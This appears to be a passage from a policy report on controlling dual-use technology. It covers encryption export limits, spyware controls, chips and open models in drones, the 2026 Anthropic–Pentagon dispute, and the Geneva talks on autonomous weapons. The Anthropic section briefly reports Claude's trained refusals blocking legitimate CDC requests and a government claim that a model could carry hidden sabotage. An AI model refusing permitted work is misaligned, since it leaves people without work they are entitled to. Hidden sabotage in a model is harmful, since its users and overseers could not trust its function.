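Governments have tried before to control code that had already begun to spread. In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Companies could generally sell abroad only products with short keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tests a billion per second can try them all in 18 minutes, but would need about 10²² years for a 128-bit key. Computers were slower then, but in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 machines.

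Strong encryption was already available abroad. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free program, PGP, in 1991, and it soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. Meanwhile MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan back into a computer.

In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls in a way the government could read. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves. Each call began with a block of data identifying the key that investigators should request, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from faking this block. In 1994 Matt Blaze of Bell Labs showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts and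 less than an hour. The chip then encrypted the call as usual, but the government couldn't decrypt it. Hardly anyone wanted the chip anyway, because encryption without a government key was available.

In January 2000 the United States lifted most of its export limits on encryption. The limits had failed because encryption was published mathematics that anyone could copy, foreign companies could sell it, and online commerce needed it. But they had delayed strong encryption for ordinary users, who mostly accept whatever their software provides. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many websites fall back on the weak keys that the limits had required for exported software.

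### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on which exports of weapons and dual-use goods to control. In December 2013 its 41 members added to the control list tools for "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to extract data or change how programs run. They wanted to stop companies such as Italy's Hacking Team from selling spyware to repressive governments. The controls covered the products that create, deliver and command the spyware, and the technology for developing it. They left out the spyware itself so that a traveller with an infected laptop would not become an illegal exporter.

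Defenders use much of the same technology as attackers. A researcher who explains a newly found flaw to a foreign manufacturer may have to send code that exploits it. The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in 2015 and withdrew it after receiving more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. In 2017 the Wassenaar states exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The United States adopted its own rule only in 2021, eight years after the original agreement.

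The drafters described a technique, although the harm depended on the buyer. An engineer who writes too broad a target profile makes much the same mistake. If 20 out of 1,000 exports that use the technique go to abusive police forces, officials must examine 50 applications for each one they want to stop, while urgent repairs wait for a licence.

Export controls worked better against identifiable sellers, such as spyware companies, than against published mathematics, because the companies have offices and their customers keep needing updates. In 2016, after a leak had revealed Hacking Team's customers, Italy withdrew the company's general export licence, so it had to apply for approval for each sale outside the European Union.

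### Chips and open models in drones

Few factories can make advanced chips, and nobody can copy one over the Internet, so they look easier to control than software. But the American export controls of 2023 were aimed at chips for training large AI models. A chip's score under these rules is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, scores about 15,800. The most powerful module in the Jetson Orin family, the kind of small computer found in Russian drones, scores about 1,100. Many gaming graphics cards score higher than that module, so a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover ordinary consumer goods.

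The United States has banned most exports of electronics to Russia since 2022, but modules still get through. They are small enough that 10,000 would fit in a van if each took up half a litre in its packaging.

A ban can still make them more expensive, and it is possible to estimate how much that matters. Suppose a drone costs *c* without the module, and the module raises its chance of hitting from *p*₀ to *p*₁. The module lowers the cost per hit as long as its price is below

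*c* · (*p*₁/*p*₀ − 1)

In Bondar's estimates, drones hit their targets 15% of the time without onboard guidance and 75% of the time with it. At those rates, adding a guidance module to a hypothetical $1,000 drone lowers the cost per hit as long as the module costs less than $4,000. If smuggling triples the module's price from $300 to $900, the cost per hit rises from about $1,730 to $2,530, but without the module it is almost $6,700. An army will therefore not give up onboard guidance because of price alone, though it might in a real shortage.

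Developers cannot recall software once they have published it. The American researcher Joseph Redmon was the lead developer of YOLO, a free and very fast program for recognising objects in pictures. In 2020 he announced that he had stopped working on computer vision, partly because of its military uses. The program stayed online, and others released an improved version within months. Developers of an open model can attach a licence that forbids its use in weapons, but an army at war is unlikely to obey it, and the model does not send its developers any information about how it is used.

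### Google and Project Maven

A company that has not published its software has more control over who uses it. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to find objects in drone video, and hired Google to help. When Google's staff found out, more than 3,000 signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war". In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

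Google could withdraw its engineers from Project Maven, but it could not withdraw TensorFlow, the software library it was using for the project, because it had made the library freely available in 2015. Other companies took over the work, and Maven grew into the system that American forces have used for targeting in Iran. Google's withdrawal changed who did the work, and perhaps delayed it, but gave Google no lasting influence over the result. In 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

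### What Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

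Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic wanted a say in its operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits, but that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to request one. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), citing media reports, identifies the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told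 the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The judge in California, Rita Lin, found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms. If it had, the Pentagon would have been right to refuse, because a crew with a minute to stop a missile has no time to call a supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

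Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he issued formal designations under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

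### What a supplier can do after delivery

The lawsuits depended partly on the technical question of what a supplier can still control when someone else is using its model. That depends mainly on who runs the computers.

| | The supplier hosts the model | The customer runs a copy | The supplier has published the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing requests | Possible, unless the contract or design prevents it | No | No |
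| Blocking a request | Filters, and refusals trained into the model | Only refusals trained in beforehand | The same, but users can train them away |
| Changing the model | At any time | Only by offering a new version | No |
| Ending access | At once | No, but it can withhold new versions | No |

Anthropic's ordinary commercial service can detect and sometimes block harmful use as it happens. The Pentagon's version, Claude Gov, records risk scores but can't intervene, and Anthropic doesn't see the scores. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before it completely replaced the old one. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the contract's two prohibitions.

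Training is the exception, because its effects remain in the copy. Like an operator who has lost the link to a munition, the supplier must rely on what was built in beforehand. Trained refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

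Hosting also has limits as a form of control. A request to mark every truck in a set of pictures looks much the same for a traffic survey as for an attack. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, said in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that a model available only through the cloud almost by definition can't power an autonomous weapon. His reason was that such weapons generally operate without a data link. This is true of a drone under jamming, but a ship's gun could be wired to a server on board. A hosted model could also help write the targeting software that engineers load into a drone before launch.

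### Two rulings on the same dispute

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because each law had its own route for challenges. In California, Lin suspended the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations on 26 March, and ruled against the government on 27 August. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond first. The law behind the suspended designation concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, and she found that openly insisting on contract terms does not fit that description. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

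The government first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but later dropped this argument and claimed that a future version might contain hidden sabotage. Thompson's doctored compiler showed that this danger is real, and testing may not reveal it. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect.

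The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers technology that "any person" might manipulate to affect its function. The majority reasoned that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the two judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under this law. They said they did not disagree with the Californian ruling, since the law in that case requires a bad motive.

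The majority had a point about reliability, because even if Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's terms, a refusal left over from training could still have stopped Claude in the middle of a permitted task. But other companies also train their models to refuse some requests, so on this reading the Pentagon could designate almost any of them. Anthropic similarly argues in its request for a rehearing that the judges turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the court for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to a narrower purpose.

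Anthropic filed that request on 13 October and the government opposed it on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably grant it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Other agencies can use Anthropic's products, and the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying its Mythos model in the spring, according to news reports in the court record.

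The Pentagon did depend on Claude, but only temporarily. It used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon was still moving classified work to other suppliers and aimed to finish by October. Leaving one supplier thus took about seven months. The Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models, so it did not become less dependent on AI.

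### Who should set the limits?

The first argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons, but not the head of a company. The second is that soldiers need to know that a tool will work when they use it. In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the military's supply chain "besides weapons developers". RedState, although sympathetic to the Pentagon, reports that Anthropic did allow weapons development, so Michael appears to have overstated the restrictions. Horowitz adds that a company that doubts the Pentagon will follow the law has a reason to sell it nothing, not just to object to autonomous weapons.

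These are good arguments against letting a supplier interfere in an operation, but they don't show that a company must sell for every use. The Pentagon can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. "All lawful uses" also lets the executive branch decide first what is lawful, in areas where Congress has written few specific rules.

A maker often knows the weaknesses of its product better than the buyer does. Horowitz thinks Anthropic is probably right that language models are not fit to run autonomous weapons, and says the Pentagon was not asking for this. But unreliability justifies a restriction only until the models become reliable. A better clause would state what evidence ends the restriction, such as a set number of trials without an error in agreed conditions. Unreliability doesn't justify the ban on mass surveillance, because better models make surveillance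 more intrusive. That ban is a political judgement about privacy, and Anthropic can defend it only by claiming a right to decline the work.

OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, appears to have obtained similar limits in its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it announced as Anthropic's talks broke down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Outsiders would need to see the full contracts to know whether OpenAI's limits are looser than Anthropic's would have been, or whether the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic than to the limits.

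Neither set of terms would have affected the drone in Zaporizhzhia, because its builders did not need a contract with an AI company.

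## What states have agreed and refused to agree

States can limit the weapons they use, whoever supplies them, and can promise one another to do so. Some have written national rules. States have jointly agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and a list of measures for controlling them, but not on whether those measures should be binding.

### The American review procedure

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive does not ban any kind of weapon. It requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons twice, on top of the usual tests and legal review. Whether a weapon needs this extra approval depends on what it does and who supervises it:

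| Weapon | Senior review? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An operator chooses the targets | No | A guided missile fired at a chosen tank |
| Under supervision, it defends a crewed ship, vehicle or base against sudden or massed attacks, and targets only objects | No | Phalanx |
| Under supervision, it defends an uncrewed vehicle or vessel on operations, and targets only objects | No, since 2023 | A gun on a robot boat that shoots at drones |
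| It uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | No | A jammer that chooses which radars to disrupt |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes | The example munition |

An autonomous weapon that targets people therefore needs the senior review even if it only defends a base.

The first review takes place before formal development begins. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve, based on the design and the plans. For the example munition, they would ask whether the commander can exercise appropriate judgment over its use, and whether it will finish its search within the intended time and area or, if it can't, break off or request input from the operator. They would also ask how the designers have guarded against failure and tampering, how they will test the munition, and what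 a preliminary legal review found.

The second review takes place before the forces receive the weapon. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials now require evidence from realistic tests, an interface that trained operators can understand, written procedures for using the weapon, and a completed legal review. If the software later changes how it operates, for example through machine learning, the weapon must be tested again.

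The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal one, if there is an urgent military need. Officials could use this exception often in a war, when they can describe almost any new weapon as urgently needed.

Requiring three signatures makes it harder for one office to get a weapon approved. But all three officials work for the same government, and the directive is internal policy that the Pentagon can change without Congress's consent. Congress has asked the Pentagon to notify it within 30 days of any change. The White House ordered a new version in June 2026, so the exemptions and the waiver may change again.

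### Britain, China and Russia

In 2022 Britain's defence ministry ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain's delegation in Geneva has since explained that this may require little at the moment of attack. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, Britain said that human control mechanisms are "only one facet" of what is needed to comply with the law. It warned against focusing too narrowly on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life. In this view, a human must judge whether an attack's expected effects are lawful, but does not always have to choose the target.

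China favours banning some autonomous weapons but describes them very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes while it carries out its task, nobody can stop it, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that go beyond human expectations. A weapon with an off switch lacks the third feature, and China calls weapons acceptable if humans can suspend them at any time. Even a munition that nobody can recall would probably fall outside the ban if it kept to a fixed profile, because it would not learn.

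Russia's delegation said in September 2026 that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions or restrictions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, also records Russia's view that human control is important but that each state should decide its "forms and methods". A state that defines control for itself can easily choose a definition that its own weapons meet. Russia could say, for instance, that its operators controlled the Zaporizhzhia drone because they chose the petrol station.

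All four governments accept that humans must have some role. None of their positions clearly rules out the example munition, as long as its operator can abort the attack.

### The draft of December 2025

From 2024 to 2026 the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the expert group in Geneva. The group worked on a set of "elements" that states could later turn into an instrument, which might be a treaty or something weaker. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its draft of 18 December, says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use of these weapons lawful. States should ensure this through measures that include the following:

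- The weapon operates under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
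- People can deactivate it "in a timely manner", or it has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.
- It operates only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

The second measure lists the same mission limits that the commander sets for the example munition. But the draft contains no numbers, so a nine-hour search of a whole province could satisfy the measure just as a half-hour search of 50 km² could. The fourth measure joins its two halves with "and/or", so a munition with a timer but no radio receiver could comply, even though nobody could call it off.

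The word "significantly" leaves another gap, because small changes can add up. Suppose the munition's software may enlarge the search area by 10% whenever it finds nothing, because nobody considers 10% significant. After ten such steps, the area has grown from 50 to 130 km². At the invented error rate used earlier, the camera version's chance of a false match if the truck isn't there rises from 63% to 93%. In den Bosch later chose "material", which he thought clearer than "substantially", the word in an intermediate draft. A better rule would compare the total change with the limits the commander originally approved.

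### What states took out

In den Bosch circulated a new draft in July and revised it on 3 September. The next day, with time running out, he proposed to "stop the clock". According to Human Rights Watch, the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, although the official date of adoption is the 4th. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. It differs from the earlier drafts in several ways:

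| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| The law that users must follow | International law, in particular IHL | IHL, or the law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | No reference |
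| Making and stockpiling unlawful weapons | States shall refrain from it, with narrow exceptions | No such paragraph |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not in the December draft, but required in July | No reference |

The states deliberately reversed the word order of "judgement and control". Israel had argued that people might read the old phrase as requiring a human to control the weapon throughout its operation. In the new phrase, "human" applies only to "judgement". Software that keeps a munition inside its search area could then count as control, and the commander could finish exercising judgement before launch. Greece accepted the new order because the accompanying text made clear that humans exercise control.

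This brings the phrase closer to the American position. In March the United States had refused to accept "human control" at all and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Singapore objected to a proposal that would have required people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. It said that threats in air defence arrive within seconds and a human could not usefully intervene.

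The ICRC did not insist on continuous control either. It told the group that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. By that standard, the new wording is not necessarily much weaker. A commander who sends the munition over an empty desert can limit its effects without watching it, but the same settings might not be enough over a town, and calling them "control" would not make the attack lawful.

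The change in which laws users must follow is harder to assess. Human Rights Watch says the report now covers only IHL, while In den Bosch said users must comply with "international law applicable in armed conflict". His phrase is broader, since human rights law and the rules on when states may use force can also apply during a war. Neither version has much bearing on police use of such weapons in peacetime, which is one of the uses the ICRC fears.

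In den Bosch removed the paragraph on making and stockpiling weapons in his revision of 3 September. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Germany, Ireland, New Zealand and others expressed regret, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, though most were prepared to go on without the paragraph. A rule only on use lets a state stockpile weapons that it has promised not to use, and a state that is losing a war will be tempted to use them.

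### The argument over predictability

In July the draft still required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) considered this clause essential, together with the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed definitions of the four terms, which fit the example munition as follows:

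- **Reliability** is the probability that the weapon functions correctly. A munition that confuses half a per cent of lorries with its target may be reliable enough for a desert but not for a car park.
- **Predictability** means that people can anticipate its behaviour under foreseeable conditions. A munition with a low average error rate is still hard to predict if its errors come in clusters.
- **Traceability** means that people can record and later reconstruct what it detected and did. A munition that sends no reports and destroys its log would fail.
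- **Explainability** means that people can understand its inputs, outputs and behaviour. Engineers might find, for example, that the software recognises a truck by the mud around it.

The revision of 3 September already omitted explainability. The United States then said it would prefer to delete the whole clause. Israel agreed, objecting especially to "traceable", and said that the terms set no precise standard and that their connection with IHL was unclear. Türkiye accepted "adequately" reliable but argued that nobody can guarantee that a learning system, or a human operator, will be absolutely predictable.

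Pakistan agreed that absolute predictability is impossible and offered to qualify the word. It asked how anyone could be held accountable without a record of what happened. Switzerland asked how users could estimate civilian damage if they could not predict the weapon's effects. These replies answer the Turkish objection, because a clause can require a measured error rate under stated conditions without requiring certainty. Israel's point about vague terms is fair, but the definitions proposed that same afternoon could have resolved the problem.

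The adopted report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects, according to In den Bosch. A careful state could read nearly everything in the deleted clause into that requirement, but a less careful one could give its commanders a manual with average results and keep no log, since the report doesn't mention traceability.

### A wider definition, and measures that may be optional

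In den Bosch said on the record that the final definition covers any weapon that "is capable of" selecting and engaging targets by itself, whatever main function its designers intended. This breadth is the definition's one clear strength. The United Nations transcript shows that the group considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose but did not adopt them. The definition therefore covers a drone that can carry out a whole mission alone, even if its maker advertises that a human gives approval.

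The definition makes an exception for a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves identified. This resembles the American category of semi-autonomous weapons and has the same difficulty with formations that scatter. In den Bosch tried to limit the exception so that a weapon still counts as autonomous if humans choose only a class of targets and the weapon finds the members. The example munition counts as autonomous under this limit because it works that way.

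States also disagree about whether all the measures for human control must be applied. The ICRC treats all of them as a minimum, although their details vary. Canada said they are not cumulative obligations, so a state could choose those that suit the situation. On Canada's reading, a commander could apply only the measure on duration, send the camera munition over a crowded motorway for ten minutes, and claim to have applied one of the agreed measures. The attack could still violate IHL, but the list would not have helped prevent it.

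The draft of 3 September said that those who exercise judgment should consider certain factors "as feasible". Sri Lanka feared that, under this wording, armies would treat human control as unfeasible during intense fighting. Its concern was reasonable, since a shortage of time is the main reason armies give for delegating decisions. But a rule that demanded the impossible would also fail, and Singapore's air-defence crew has only seconds. It would be safer to apply "feasible" to the means of control and leave the duty to control the effects unconditional.

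Some changes were mostly about style. Russia wanted to replace "it is prohibited to use" these weapons in certain ways with "must not be used". Norway replied that the two mean more or less the same, but that "prohibited" better suited an instrument that would ban some weapons and regulate others. Türkiye's statement the following evening suggests that the text ended up using "must". Türkiye then put on record that such words reflect only the obligations each state already has, and that the report should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

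The July draft had also lacked two rules the ICRC wanted: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule restricting targets to objects that are military by nature.

### "Develop" instead of "negotiate"

By September, 76 states supported opening negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, about 55% of its 128 parties. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any one party can keep negotiations from starting.

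Consensus among 128 states is difficult even without determined opponents. If each state had a 99% chance of accepting a text and decided independently, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. Real states follow their allies and trade concessions, so the figure is only an illustration, but it helps explain why a chair removes any paragraph that one or two delegations can't accept.

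The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for their five-yearly review conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

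In the early hours of 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two more years to work out an instrument. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", as the conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature. It may propose a binding protocol, but no state has promised to accept one.

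Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument is still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) also reports the ICRC's regret that states had missed the chance to begin negotiations immediately. Both reactions are fair. The group can now draft an instrument, whereas its previous mandate was only to formulate elements. But the UN Secretary-General had wanted states to finish a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and the earliest likely date is now 2028.

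The ICRC pointed out that 163 states had supported a call to negotiate an instrument when a UN General Assembly committee voted in October. That is far more than the 76 that demanded immediate treaty talks, because a vote for a resolution commits a state to less and because the 163 include states outside the CCW. The Assembly decides by majority, so supporters could start negotiations there. They could also negotiate on their own, as the states that banned anti-personnel mines did in 1997. Either route could produce a stricter text, but it would bind only the states that joined, which would probably not include the United States, Russia or Israel.

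### Does existing law suffice?

The Lieber Institute sets out the three main American arguments against a treaty. The first is that international humanitarian law already requires human judgment where it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precaution. The second is that a fixed standard of control would hold back armies whose enemies ignore it. The third is that commanders, operators and those who approve a weapon remain responsible for what it does, whatever its level of autonomy.

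The first argument is strong against a treaty that only repeats international humanitarian law, because that law already bans indiscriminate attacks, whether a human or a machine picks the target. Russia goes further and expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war, which is possible if an accurate munition replaces a barrage.

States disagree about what existing law means for these weapons. The ICRC reads it as requiring humans to make the legal judgement for every strike before they activate the weapon, while others would let a weapon verify some targets itself. An army can apply either reading in good faith. Austria therefore warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Existing law also does not explicitly ban weapons that autonomously target people, so a state that wants such a ban needs a new rule.

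Campaigners add that delay benefits those who do nothing. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International, who wanted negotiations to open before these weapons become entrenched in military practice. Her concern reflects the Collingridge dilemma, in which technologies become harder to control once they are entrenched. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office also fears that armed groups and criminals will get hold of autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. A treaty would help less with that danger, since criminals don't sign treaties and much of the software they need is free, but it could still make it harder to buy complete weapons from a manufacturer.

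The American argument about enemies can be used for a treaty as well as against one. An army that limits itself alone may lose an advantage, and a treaty is the usual way to make the other side accept the same limits. But a treaty works only if each side can tell whether the other is complying.

### How could anyone check?

Autonomy is much harder to see than missile silos, which inspectors can count in satellite images, or chemicals, which they can sample at a plant. Two drones may have the same hardware, but one needs an operator's approval to attack while the other attacks by itself, and the difference may be one line in a settings file. Even after an attack, public information doesn't always show how far humans were involved, as Anews notes.

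Suppose a state owns 1,000 munitions and has put forbidden software on 50 of them. Inspectors who examine 60 at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. They can check each munition by comparing its software's hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, with the hash of an approved version. But after the inspectors leave, the state can install the forbidden software on all 1,000 in an afternoon, whereas breaking a limit on missiles would require building something large enough to notice.

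Few states would allow even this much inspection. Anyone who knows a munition's target profile can design decoys or learn to hide from it. A hash does not reveal the software, but somebody has to examine the approved version first, and a state will hesitate to show that to a possible enemy.

Some rules would be easier to check than others because they depend partly on hardware:

| Rule | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
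|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | How many warheads the weapon carries | Many weapons launched together |
| Duration | How long its fuel and battery last | A shorter limit that exists only in software |
| Power to abort | Whether it has a receiver and obeys a test command | A wartime setting that ignores the command |
| Types of target | How it responds to test objects | A different profile installed later |
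| Human approval | Records of a particular strike | An operator who approved without looking |

A ban on long-endurance munitions without a receiver would be easier to verify than a ban on weapons that choose targets without approval. But it would forbid some harmless weapons and permit any dangerous weapon that had a receiver.

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking attacks instead of weapons stockpiles. An army would record what the operator saw and ordered during each attack, keep the record secret, and give an international body a cryptographic hash of it. If somebody later disputed a strike, the army could show the record, and the body could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it since.

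This scheme would let an honest army prove its case without publishing its methods. It would not stop an army from recording a false approval, and an operator who gives real approval in two seconds still leaves a valid record. It would also help little if a munition lost its link before it found a target, because there would be no approval to record. The scheme also requires traceability, which the expert group removed from its report.

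A rule can be useful without inspections. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and states have largely kept to it. The ban gives armies a reason not to buy such lasers and manufacturers a reason not to offer them. But few armies had much to gain from blinding lasers, whereas jamming gives every army at the front a reason to let its drones choose targets. States would be more tempted to break a treaty on autonomous weapons, and there would be equally little verification.

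### What the American and Chinese leaders put in writing

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, the same month as the Geneva conference. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe them. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

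The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even if both leaders said this, "involved" could describe the operator who studies a target on video, the officer who spends 20 seconds approving it, or the commander who only decides to launch.

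The United States and China have put a narrower commitment in writing. After President Biden met President Xi in Lima in November 2024, both governments published accounts saying that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
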